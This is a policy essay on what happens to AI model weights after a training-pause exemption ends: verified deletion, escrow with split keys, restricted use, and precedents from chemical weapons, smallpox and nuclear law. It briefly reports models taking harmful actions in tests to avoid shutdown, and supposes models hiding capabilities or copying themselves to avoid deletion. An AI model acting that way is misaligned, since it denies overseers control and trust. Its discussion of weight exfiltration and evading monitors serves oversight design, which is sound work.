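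Under the opinion, if the developer makes the model anonymous, so that nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data from it, EU privacy law no longer applies to its later use, and the earlier breach doesn't make that use unlawful. The opinion is guidance for regulators and does not itself order anybody to delete a model.

Two courts ruling on copyright in November 2025 disagreed about whether a model contains its training data. On 4 November the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because its weights did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that this was copying, and that OpenAI had to stop and pay damages. The Munich court did not order OpenAI to destroy a model, although a developer that can't remove memorised lyrics might have to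 retrain the model or withdraw it.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with American authors, also from 2025, similarly required the company to destroy its pirated book files but let it keep the models.

These rules are law, but they are of limited use for a pause because they cover the data used to train a model, while a pause would cover the amount of computation used and what the model can do. A privacy regulator would have no reason to act against a medical model trained entirely on lawful, anonymous records, even if the model could also design a virus. The law establishing a pause would therefore need to include a separate power to order destruction.

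### How a holder could show that it has deleted a model

A holder can give an authority better evidence than an oath, and some of it is cheap:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and access logs from the first day of the run | The location of every known copy, and who opened or moved it | Copies that someone made outside the logged system |
| Erasure in front of inspectors | The holder wiped or shredded these drives | Every other drive |
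| Destruction of the encryption keys | Nobody can read the encrypted copies, including forgotten ones | Unencrypted copies, and copies of the keys |
| Proof of secure erasure | A device of known size holds only the inspector's data | Hidden capacity, and every other device |

The inventory matters most because the other methods depend on it. It should list each file's hash, location and purpose. The holder has to start it when the training run starts, because a list written after revocation contains only what the holder remembers or admits. The holder also has a practical reason to cooperate. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, told CyberScoop that companies without good records of what went into which model may have to delete too many models.

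Shredding a drive is a simpler way to destroy model weights than erasing them with software. Solid-state drives spread data over spare memory that the computer can't normally access, so overwriting every visible file may leave fragments behind. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested such drives and found that some manufacturers' built-in erase commands did not work properly. Inspectors could reasonably insist on shredding, since drives cost little compared with a training run.

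Destroying the encryption keys works well for backups. If the holder encrypts every stored copy of the weights from the start, destroying all copies of the key makes the weights unreadable, even on a forgotten tape. However, chips without special protection have to work on unencrypted weights, so anyone with deep enough access to the machines during training could copy the weights in readable form. Somebody could also write down the key, which may be only 32 bytes long. A tamper-resistant device that creates the key and never releases it reduces the risk of someone copying the key.

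A proof of secure erasure comes from cryptography. In a version that Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small devices, it works as follows:

1. The inspector establishes exactly how much memory the device has and cuts it off from other machines.
2. The inspector sends enough random data to fill all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room for anything else.
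3. The device sends back the data, or a short code that it can compute only from all of the data.
4. If the answer is correct, the device must have overwritten its old contents.

At 5 gigabytes a second, filling a 4-terabyte drive would take about 13 minutes, and reading it back would take another 13. Filling is the weak step because it may miss memory the drive keeps in reserve. A 30-terabyte drive with 7% in reserve would have 2.1 terabytes there, just enough to hide the whole model.

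### Why a second copy could still exist

Even a perfect proof concerns only the device in front of the inspector. Suppose an employee copies the weights from drive A to drive B on day 20 and takes drive B home:

1. Copying only reads drive A, so its contents stay the same.
2. On day 30 the inspector tests drive A, watches the holder erase it and tests it again.
3. Every result is the same as it would have been if drive B had never existed.
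4. The results therefore can't tell the inspector whether drive B exists.

The argument applies equally to shredding and key destruction if drive B holds an unencrypted copy. Better cryptography would not help, because the problem arose before the test began. Searching the employee's house might turn up the drive, but failing to find something that small would prove little.

Security during the run therefore matters more than the formal erasure at the end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone made a secret copy. Flawlessly erasing the original weights leaves that chance at 10%. If logs and network monitors that would have caught nine out of ten such copies raised no alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. These figures are invented. An insider who knew how the monitors worked would be harder to catch.

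The simplest precaution is to limit how fast the weights can be copied out of the data centre. If its outgoing connection carried only 10 megabits a second, sending 2 terabytes would take over eighteen days, and the compressed version would take more than four. Locked server racks and searches at the door would guard against people carrying drives out. The access logs, like the records of the model's behaviour, should be on a system that the model can't reach.

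An authority can't make up for the lack of these measures after it approves a run. If a proposed run doesn't include them, the authority should probably assume that it could never be confident the model had been destroyed, and decide on that basis whether to grant the exemption.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-known case of verified destruction. A state that joins has 30 days to declare the size and location of its stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the stocks against the declaration and seal them, then monitor their destruction in person and with instruments. The treaty defines destruction as a process that makes the chemicals unsuitable for weapons in an "essentially irreversible" way, and bans methods such as dumping them at sea.

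Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline, and inspectors could then confirm that no declared stock remained anywhere.

Much of this would suit a training pause, including the early declaration and the permanent presence of inspectors. Comparing the amount declared with the amount destroyed would not work, for the same reason as with mercury. If a government declares 1,000 tonnes and inspectors see 990 destroyed, they know that 10 tonnes are missing. But a holder that declares twelve copies of a model and destroys twelve may have made a thirteenth that morning, and inspectors could not detect it from the count.

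Even with chemicals, the inspectors could fully account only for what governments had declared. In 2011, Libya's new authorities found and declared weapons that the Gaddafi government had hidden. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and that declared stock had been destroyed by early 2016. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors had already found signs of undeclared work in samples, because chemicals leave traces in soil and equipment, but a copy of the weights on a drive leaves no comparable traces.

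### The case for destruction

The argument about profit is strongest when the exemption holder cheated. In the earlier example, the company that hid computation had spent $63 million on chips by the time it lost its exemption. If it could keep and sell the model, it might treat a fine as part of the cost of developing it.

Destroying the weights also reduces the risk of theft, at least for the copies that the authority knows about. A stored model needs guards, inspections and working locks for as long as it stays dangerous, and one lapse can release it permanently. A government that has sealed a powerful model may also change its mind and want to use it during a war or after an election, and the Rytr decision took only about a year. A later government can't undo a deletion the way it could cancel an order to leave the model alone.

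All of these benefits depend on complete deletion. If a thief already has the weights, destroying the holder's copies leaves the thief with the only copy, and defenders can no longer study what the model can do.

### Objections

The model may be the main evidence against its holder. Investigators may want to test it again, compare snapshots or find out when a dangerous behaviour first appeared, which can take weeks or months. An order to delete everything immediately might therefore help a holder hide wrongdoing. The Everalbum order included an exception for evidence. In the copyright cases, an American judge went further in May 2025 by ordering OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted. An authority should therefore freeze the model at once, keep whatever the investigation needs and set a short deadline for destruction once the case is closed.

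Deletion also prevents researchers from learning more from the model, which is one of several reasons to preserve it under guard instead. A panel cannot reverse a deletion if it later finds a mistake. Since a single failed test is often a false alarm, an authority that deleted models after one failure could end up deleting mostly harmless ones.

The last objection is that destruction can be out of proportion to the breach. In *The Deletion Remedy*, reviewed in Jotwell, law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend criticises orders to delete a model if unlawful data played any part in its training, however small. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much each side stands to lose and whether a narrower remedy would work. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* concludes that deletion is often inappropriate. It was first used in cases where companies had allegedly collected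 data unlawfully, and has since been extended to models that cause harm through their use.

The medical company whose exemption expired at four-fifths of its budget has an even stronger complaint, because it broke no rule. If its snapshot were destroyed, it would lose six months' work for missing a deadline, and it might be entitled to compensation. Destroying snapshots at expiry would also give every exemption holder a reason to hide a copy just beforehand.

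Destruction seems right if the holder obtained the model by deceit, once investigators have what they need, or if nobody can keep the model secure. It seems a poor default when an exemption has merely lapsed. In that case the authority could still order the company to delete surplus snapshots and backups. The company would lose little, and there would be fewer copies to steal. If the agreement does require destruction at expiry, the authority should state this in the exemption before the company spends anything.

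### What the developers still know

Deleting the weights doesn't erase what people learned during the run. Like chemists who worked on nerve agents, the staff keep their knowledge. They know which training methods worked, which data helped and which settings made the model fail, and they can take that knowledge to another employer. The holder will also have code, logs and test results. An order could cover some of those files, but it couldn't reasonably forbid staff to remember what was in them.

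With efficiency tripling each year, matching the deleted model a year later would cost about $35 million in chip rent instead of $104 million. The staff would save more by avoiding the mistakes they made the first time.

But that attempt would still need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, seventeen times the limit in the MIRI draft. It would occupy the 50,000-chip cluster for nearly ten days, and monitors would have a fair chance of noticing, whereas somebody with a surviving copy of the weights could start using the model immediately on a few servers. Destroying the weights forces a cheat to carry out a large training run, which a training pause is designed to detect. Some of the surviving knowledge is also useful, because a laboratory that has seen a training method produce a dangerous model can warn others without keeping the model.

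## Keeping the weights in escrow or under restricted use

Deletion is permanent, and investigators, safety researchers or the company may still need the model. Instead of ordering deletion, an authority can put the weights in escrow, where third parties hold them and release them only under agreed conditions, or leave them with the company and restrict what it does with them. No treaty or statute requires either for a model trained under an exemption, so the design below is only an illustration.

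### Locking a model with a split key

Suppose the authority revokes the exemption for the 50,000-chip run because the model has failed two tests. Escrow would take six steps:

1. Inspectors repeat a test on the snapshot and record its hash. Otherwise the company could lock away a file of random numbers.
2. A tamper-resistant device encrypts the snapshot with a new 32-byte key.
3. The device splits the key into five shares, gives one to each of five custodians and erases the key. Any three shares can rebuild it.
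4. Two or three secure sites store the encrypted file. The custodians hold only their shares.
5. Each custodian keeps a copy of a log that records every request, vote and use of a share.
6. The custodians release the model only for reasons listed in the exemption, such as a supervised safety test, a ruling that the revocation was wrong or the end of the pause.

The company also has to delete every other copy. The device should encrypt the optimiser state with a separate key, because testers need only the weights, and someone with both could resume the run where it stopped.

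The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual way to split a key in 1979. The device chooses a curve

**f(x) = s + ax + bx²**

where s is the key and a and b are random numbers. The first custodian gets f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can calculate s. The device divides each result by a large prime number and keeps only the remainder, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the key.

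For example, with a tiny key of 42, a = 7, b = 3 and the prime 101, the five shares are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. The first three custodians can recover the key as 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42.

If only the first two collude, they know 52 and 68. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one curve fits that key and both of their points, so their shares don't rule out any key. A real 32-byte key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The two also can't block a release, because the other three have enough shares. They could hand in false shares, but hashes of the shares recorded at the start would expose this.

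If three custodians lose their shares, the remaining two know no more than the two colluders did, and nobody can ever read the model again. The model is effectively destroyed by accident, which would be a serious problem if a panel had just ordered its return. Requiring only two shares would make this less likely, but then two colluders could open the model. It is better to replace a lost share while at least three remain.

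The custodians should also refresh all the shares regularly. They can do this without changing the key, and old shares don't combine with new ones. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given custodian's share. If the shares never change, the thief has about a 32% chance of collecting at least three within ten years. Refreshing them every year reduces that to about 1%. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five custodians worked for the same government.

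The choice of custodians therefore matters as much as the mathematics. If the United States and China held two shares each and Switzerland held one, either government could open the model with Swiss help. To require both governments' consent, the device could split the key into two parts, both needed to open the model, and divide each part among custodians appointed by one government. A deadlock would keep the model locked, which is the safer result. But either government could also lock the model permanently by deliberately losing its part.

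*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of holding the real identities behind AI agents and rates split control, in which several custodians each hold a share, as the most resistant to abuse. It also advises against escrow where courts can't be shown to constrain the body in charge. That advice seems right for weights too, since a government that ignores its courts could order its custodians to hand over their shares.

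Splitting the key protects the model only until three custodians combine their shares. Anyone who then has the key can open any copy of the encrypted file, for any purpose. The custodians should therefore combine their shares only inside sealed hardware that runs the approved test. They should then encrypt the model with a new key and wipe the old file.

Other methods would avoid giving anyone the whole model. The custodians could each hold a different part of the weights, or run the model jointly on data that stays encrypted. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both as open problems and found relatively little earlier work on dividing a model to share control of it. A custodian with most of the weights might be able to retrain the missing part.

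### Copies made before the lock

Escrow controls only the files that somebody has encrypted, and no proof of deletion can rule out an earlier, readable copy.

Ordinary development creates many opportunities to copy a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people end up with access to a large language model's weights because so many teams work on it. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, only for as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it.

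It would be safer to lock a model during training than after it is finished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The company could train and test the model on those chips, but the weights would be unusable elsewhere until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, released a key. If a locked model appeared in public, that would be clear evidence of a breach. Locking doesn't slow training, so the paper recommends combining it with limits on compute.

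*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few data centres throughout training and use, with security that another party can check. But it warns that security that could stop the most capable states might take many years to develop. If a pause began in 2027, escrow would therefore probably protect against careless companies and ordinary thieves sooner than against a determined government.

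### Smallpox and the trouble with temporary custody

The best-known case of international custody is the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories keep the remaining authorised stocks, one in Atlanta in the United States and one in Koltsovo in Russia. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, first set a date for destroying the stocks thirty years ago:

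| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for further research, with no fixed date |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, once crucial research is done |
| 2016 | Discuss destruction again in 2019 |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the matter in 2029 or sooner |

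WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) gives the 1999 deadline. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the 2024 position as the latest. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reported that in 2011, 27 countries backed the United States, which wanted time to develop more vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Keeping the virus has had benefits. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, and research on the virus has also helped with mpox, a related disease. But the reasons for keeping it have changed. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that most of the expert committee no longer saw a need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved, though most still wanted it for antiviral drugs. Each postponement may have been sensible, but the virus still exists 27 years after the first date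 set for its destruction. An escrow that lasts "until research is complete" could be extended repeatedly in the same way.

In June 2014, staff at another American facility found 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, so the official list of two sites holding smallpox had been wrong for decades. WHO staff and other witnesses watched the vials being destroyed. A forgotten copy of a model would be much easier to overlook than physical vials of a closely controlled virus.

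Destroying the official stocks would also achieve less than it once would have. Scientists have built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch, and the Assembly acknowledged in 2016 that the smallpox virus could be made from public information. WHO therefore bars laboratories without an official stock from holding more than 20% of the virus's genetic material. Deleting a model's weights would likewise achieve less if its developers know how to retrain it.

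The two smallpox laboratories are a weaker safeguard than split keys, because each has live virus that its government could use without the other's consent. WHO relies on inspections, usually every two years. WHO's *Smallpox* lists an inspection in Koltsovo in November 2025. WHO says inspectors visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

An escrowed model has a natural date for review. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about three and a half years a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP while staying within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. This would take more than five and a half years if efficiency doubled each year, and less than two if it rose tenfold. By then, either the locked model would be no more dangerous than what developers could lawfully train, or the authority would have lowered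 the limit. A fixed review after three years, with destruction as the default unless the custodians agree to continue, would prevent custody from becoming permanent merely because the decision kept being postponed.

### Retaking nuclear material

American nuclear law shows how a government could take custody quickly. Once the NRC has revoked a licence, section 186(c) of the Atomic Energy Act lets it immediately retake all the licensee's "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health and safety, it may take the material, or enter and operate the plant, before the usual hearing procedures.

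The U.S. Code requires just compensation for using the plant. Section 108 of the Act, which covers war and national emergencies, also requires payment for damage from the recapture.

When Congress wrote section 186 in 1954, the government already owned the nuclear material that licensees used and produced, and a note in the U.S. Code records that this continued until a 1964 amendment. An exemption could copy this arrangement by making the authority the owner of the weights and the company their licensed user. This might also weaken a claim that the authority had taken the company's property, though few companies would pay $104 million to train a model they didn't own.

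The analogy is imperfect, because a company can keep a copy of the weights it hands over. Custody also gives the government a useful model that it may not have had before, which could tempt it to take custody for that reason. To remove that temptation, the agreement should bar custodians from running an escrowed model for their own purposes.

Section 188 may be more useful for a model that people already depend on. It lets the NRC order that a plant keep operating after its licence is revoked if public convenience and necessity require it, again with compensation. If hospitals relied on a medical model, an authority with a similar power could have another organisation run it until the hospitals had a replacement.

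### Leaving the model with restrictions

A company could also keep its weights under one or more of five restrictions.

The tightest restriction allows only evaluation. Testers can already examine a model without getting its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenMined placed an Anthropic model and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that hides its contents from outsiders. Anthropic didn't see the questions, and the institute didn't see the weights. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was set up. The trial did not use the largest frontier models, which would need a bigger setup.

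A second restriction lets the company serve only its existing users, which protects those who already depend on the model and stops its use from spreading. The authority should count only users who signed up before the first official warning, or the company would spend the last weeks before the restriction takes effect recruiting more.

Under a ban on further training, the company may use the model but not improve it. The ban should cover versions tailored for individual customers. It also has to be absolute, because the MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models would still allow many small runs.

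A ban on using the model's outputs to train other models is the hardest restriction to enforce, because text generated for an ordinary customer looks much like text generated to train another model. Usage limits help a little. Under a limit of 10 million tokens a day, one account would need 274 years to collect a trillion tokens, but 10,000 accounts together would need ten days. One account could collect a billion tokens in 100 days, which might be enough to train another model in a single skill. The company could look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but it would have little reason to do so if it were running the accounts itself.

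The last restriction is a wind-down period, during which customers may continue until a fixed date. American pesticide law offers a recent example.

#### Dicamba after the court rulings

Dicamba is a weedkiller that American farmers spray over soybeans and cotton bred to survive it, but it can drift and damage other crops. According to the EPA, federal courts struck down registrations for this use in 2020 and 2024, and each time the agency issued an order on existing stocks within days.

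After the first ruling, the EPA granted two new registrations in October 2020 and extended the registration of Tavium, a product the court had left in place. All three were due to expire in December 2025 (EPA, 2024). A court in Arizona struck down all three on 6 February 2024. The EPA did not appeal (DTN, *Top 10 Ag Stories of 2024*, 2024).

The court had found that the EPA made a procedural error. Many farmers had already made their planting decisions by the time of the ruling, and DRG News (2024) quotes the head of a soybean growers' association as saying it could affect more than 50 million acres. The EPA's order of 14 February allowed limited sale and use of stocks that the manufacturers had packaged and released for shipment before the ruling and that others already held, according to AgWeb's *EPA Issues Existing Stocks Order For Dicamba Products* (2024). Farmers could spray soybeans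 until 30 June with stocks they had acquired by 31 May, according to Rutgers Plant & Pest Advisory's *Update on Xtend-specific dicamba products registration*.

The cut-off on the day of the ruling is worth copying because it gave weedkiller manufacturers nothing to gain by rushing out more product afterwards. The wind-down was too long to copy, since spraying could continue for 145 days after the ruling, more than twice the length of a sixty-day exemption. A wind-down for a model would need a limit on use as well as an end date, because a model can answer any number of questions, whereas stocks of weedkiller run down as farmers use them. If the authority revoked the exemption because the model was dangerous, there should be no wind-down.

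#### Withdrawing a model from the European market

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission need only find the step necessary and appropriate. It may also ask for safeguards, but only if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

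The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. An authority could use the same approach, since a company that proposes its own restrictions can't easily claim later that they were impossible to follow.

The Commission's power under the EU AI Act's *Article 93* has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have used it as of early December 2026. In August it requested information, a milder step of the kind the Act's *Article 91* covers. Article 93 would be of limited use in enforcing a pause, because a developer whose model is withdrawn from sale in the EU keeps the weights and can still sell the model elsewhere.

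### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

At least one developer has committed itself to the opposite of deletion. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, the company promised to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as it exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

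- In tests with fictional scenarios, some models took harmful actions to avoid being shut down and replaced.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he also wanted practical ways to keep using old models.

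Anthropic has since qualified and extended the promise in a document on the character it wants its models to have. The document makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, but also says Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise to keep other models available after retirement, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models served.

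An order to destroy a model would therefore override the promise rather than break it. The promise probably doesn't cover an unfinished snapshot from a revoked run, since the company would not have released it or used it much.

The first of Anthropic's reasons is also an argument for escrow. If a model has learned from its training data that failing a test leads to deletion, it may be more likely to hide what it can do or try to copy itself. Escrow might weaken that motive. The authority should give this argument only a little weight, because the evidence comes from invented scenarios and a model might resist being put in escrow just as much.

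### Matching the outcome to the case

The table gives a default for each way an exemption can end badly. The defaults are judgements based on the precedents above and don't come from any draft agreement.

| Case | Default | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption lapses without fault | The company keeps the model for its approved purpose, with no further training and no training of other models on its outputs | It broke no rule, and taking the model would give every holder a reason to hide a copy before expiry | It can go on using a model larger than anyone else may train |
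| Revocation for a serious breach | Escrow during the investigation, then destruction | The company can't profit from cheating | Society may lose a safe and useful model because of its owner's conduct |
| Revocation because the model is dangerous | Escrow, with evaluation only | Researchers can study the danger, and a panel can correct a mistake | A later government may want to use the model, and custody may never end |
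| Theft of the weights | Escrow of the remaining copies, with evaluation only | Defenders need the model to find out what the thief can do with it | Every surviving copy could also be stolen, and the company may have done nothing wrong |

The first default depends on the size of the run. Restricted use seems proportionate for the medical company, whose snapshot used four times the MIRI limit. A frontier laboratory whose exemption lapsed at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would hold a model trained with forty times the limit. The authority might reasonably require escrow in that case until the laboratory had passed a full set of tests.

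After a breach, what should happen to the weights depends largely on whether the breach made the model more capable. The company that hid computation at a second cloud provider has a more capable model as a result, so destroying the weights removes the benefit. If a company only filed its reports late, its model is no more capable for it, and a fine would be enough.

Dangerous models are the hardest case, because defenders would learn more from a more capable model, but its theft from escrow would also do more harm. If inspectors can't vouch for the custodians' security, destroying the model is the better choice once the tests are finished.

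Some cases will fit two rows, for example when investigators of a breach discover that the model is also dangerous. The authority should then start with escrow, because the custodians can still destroy the model later.
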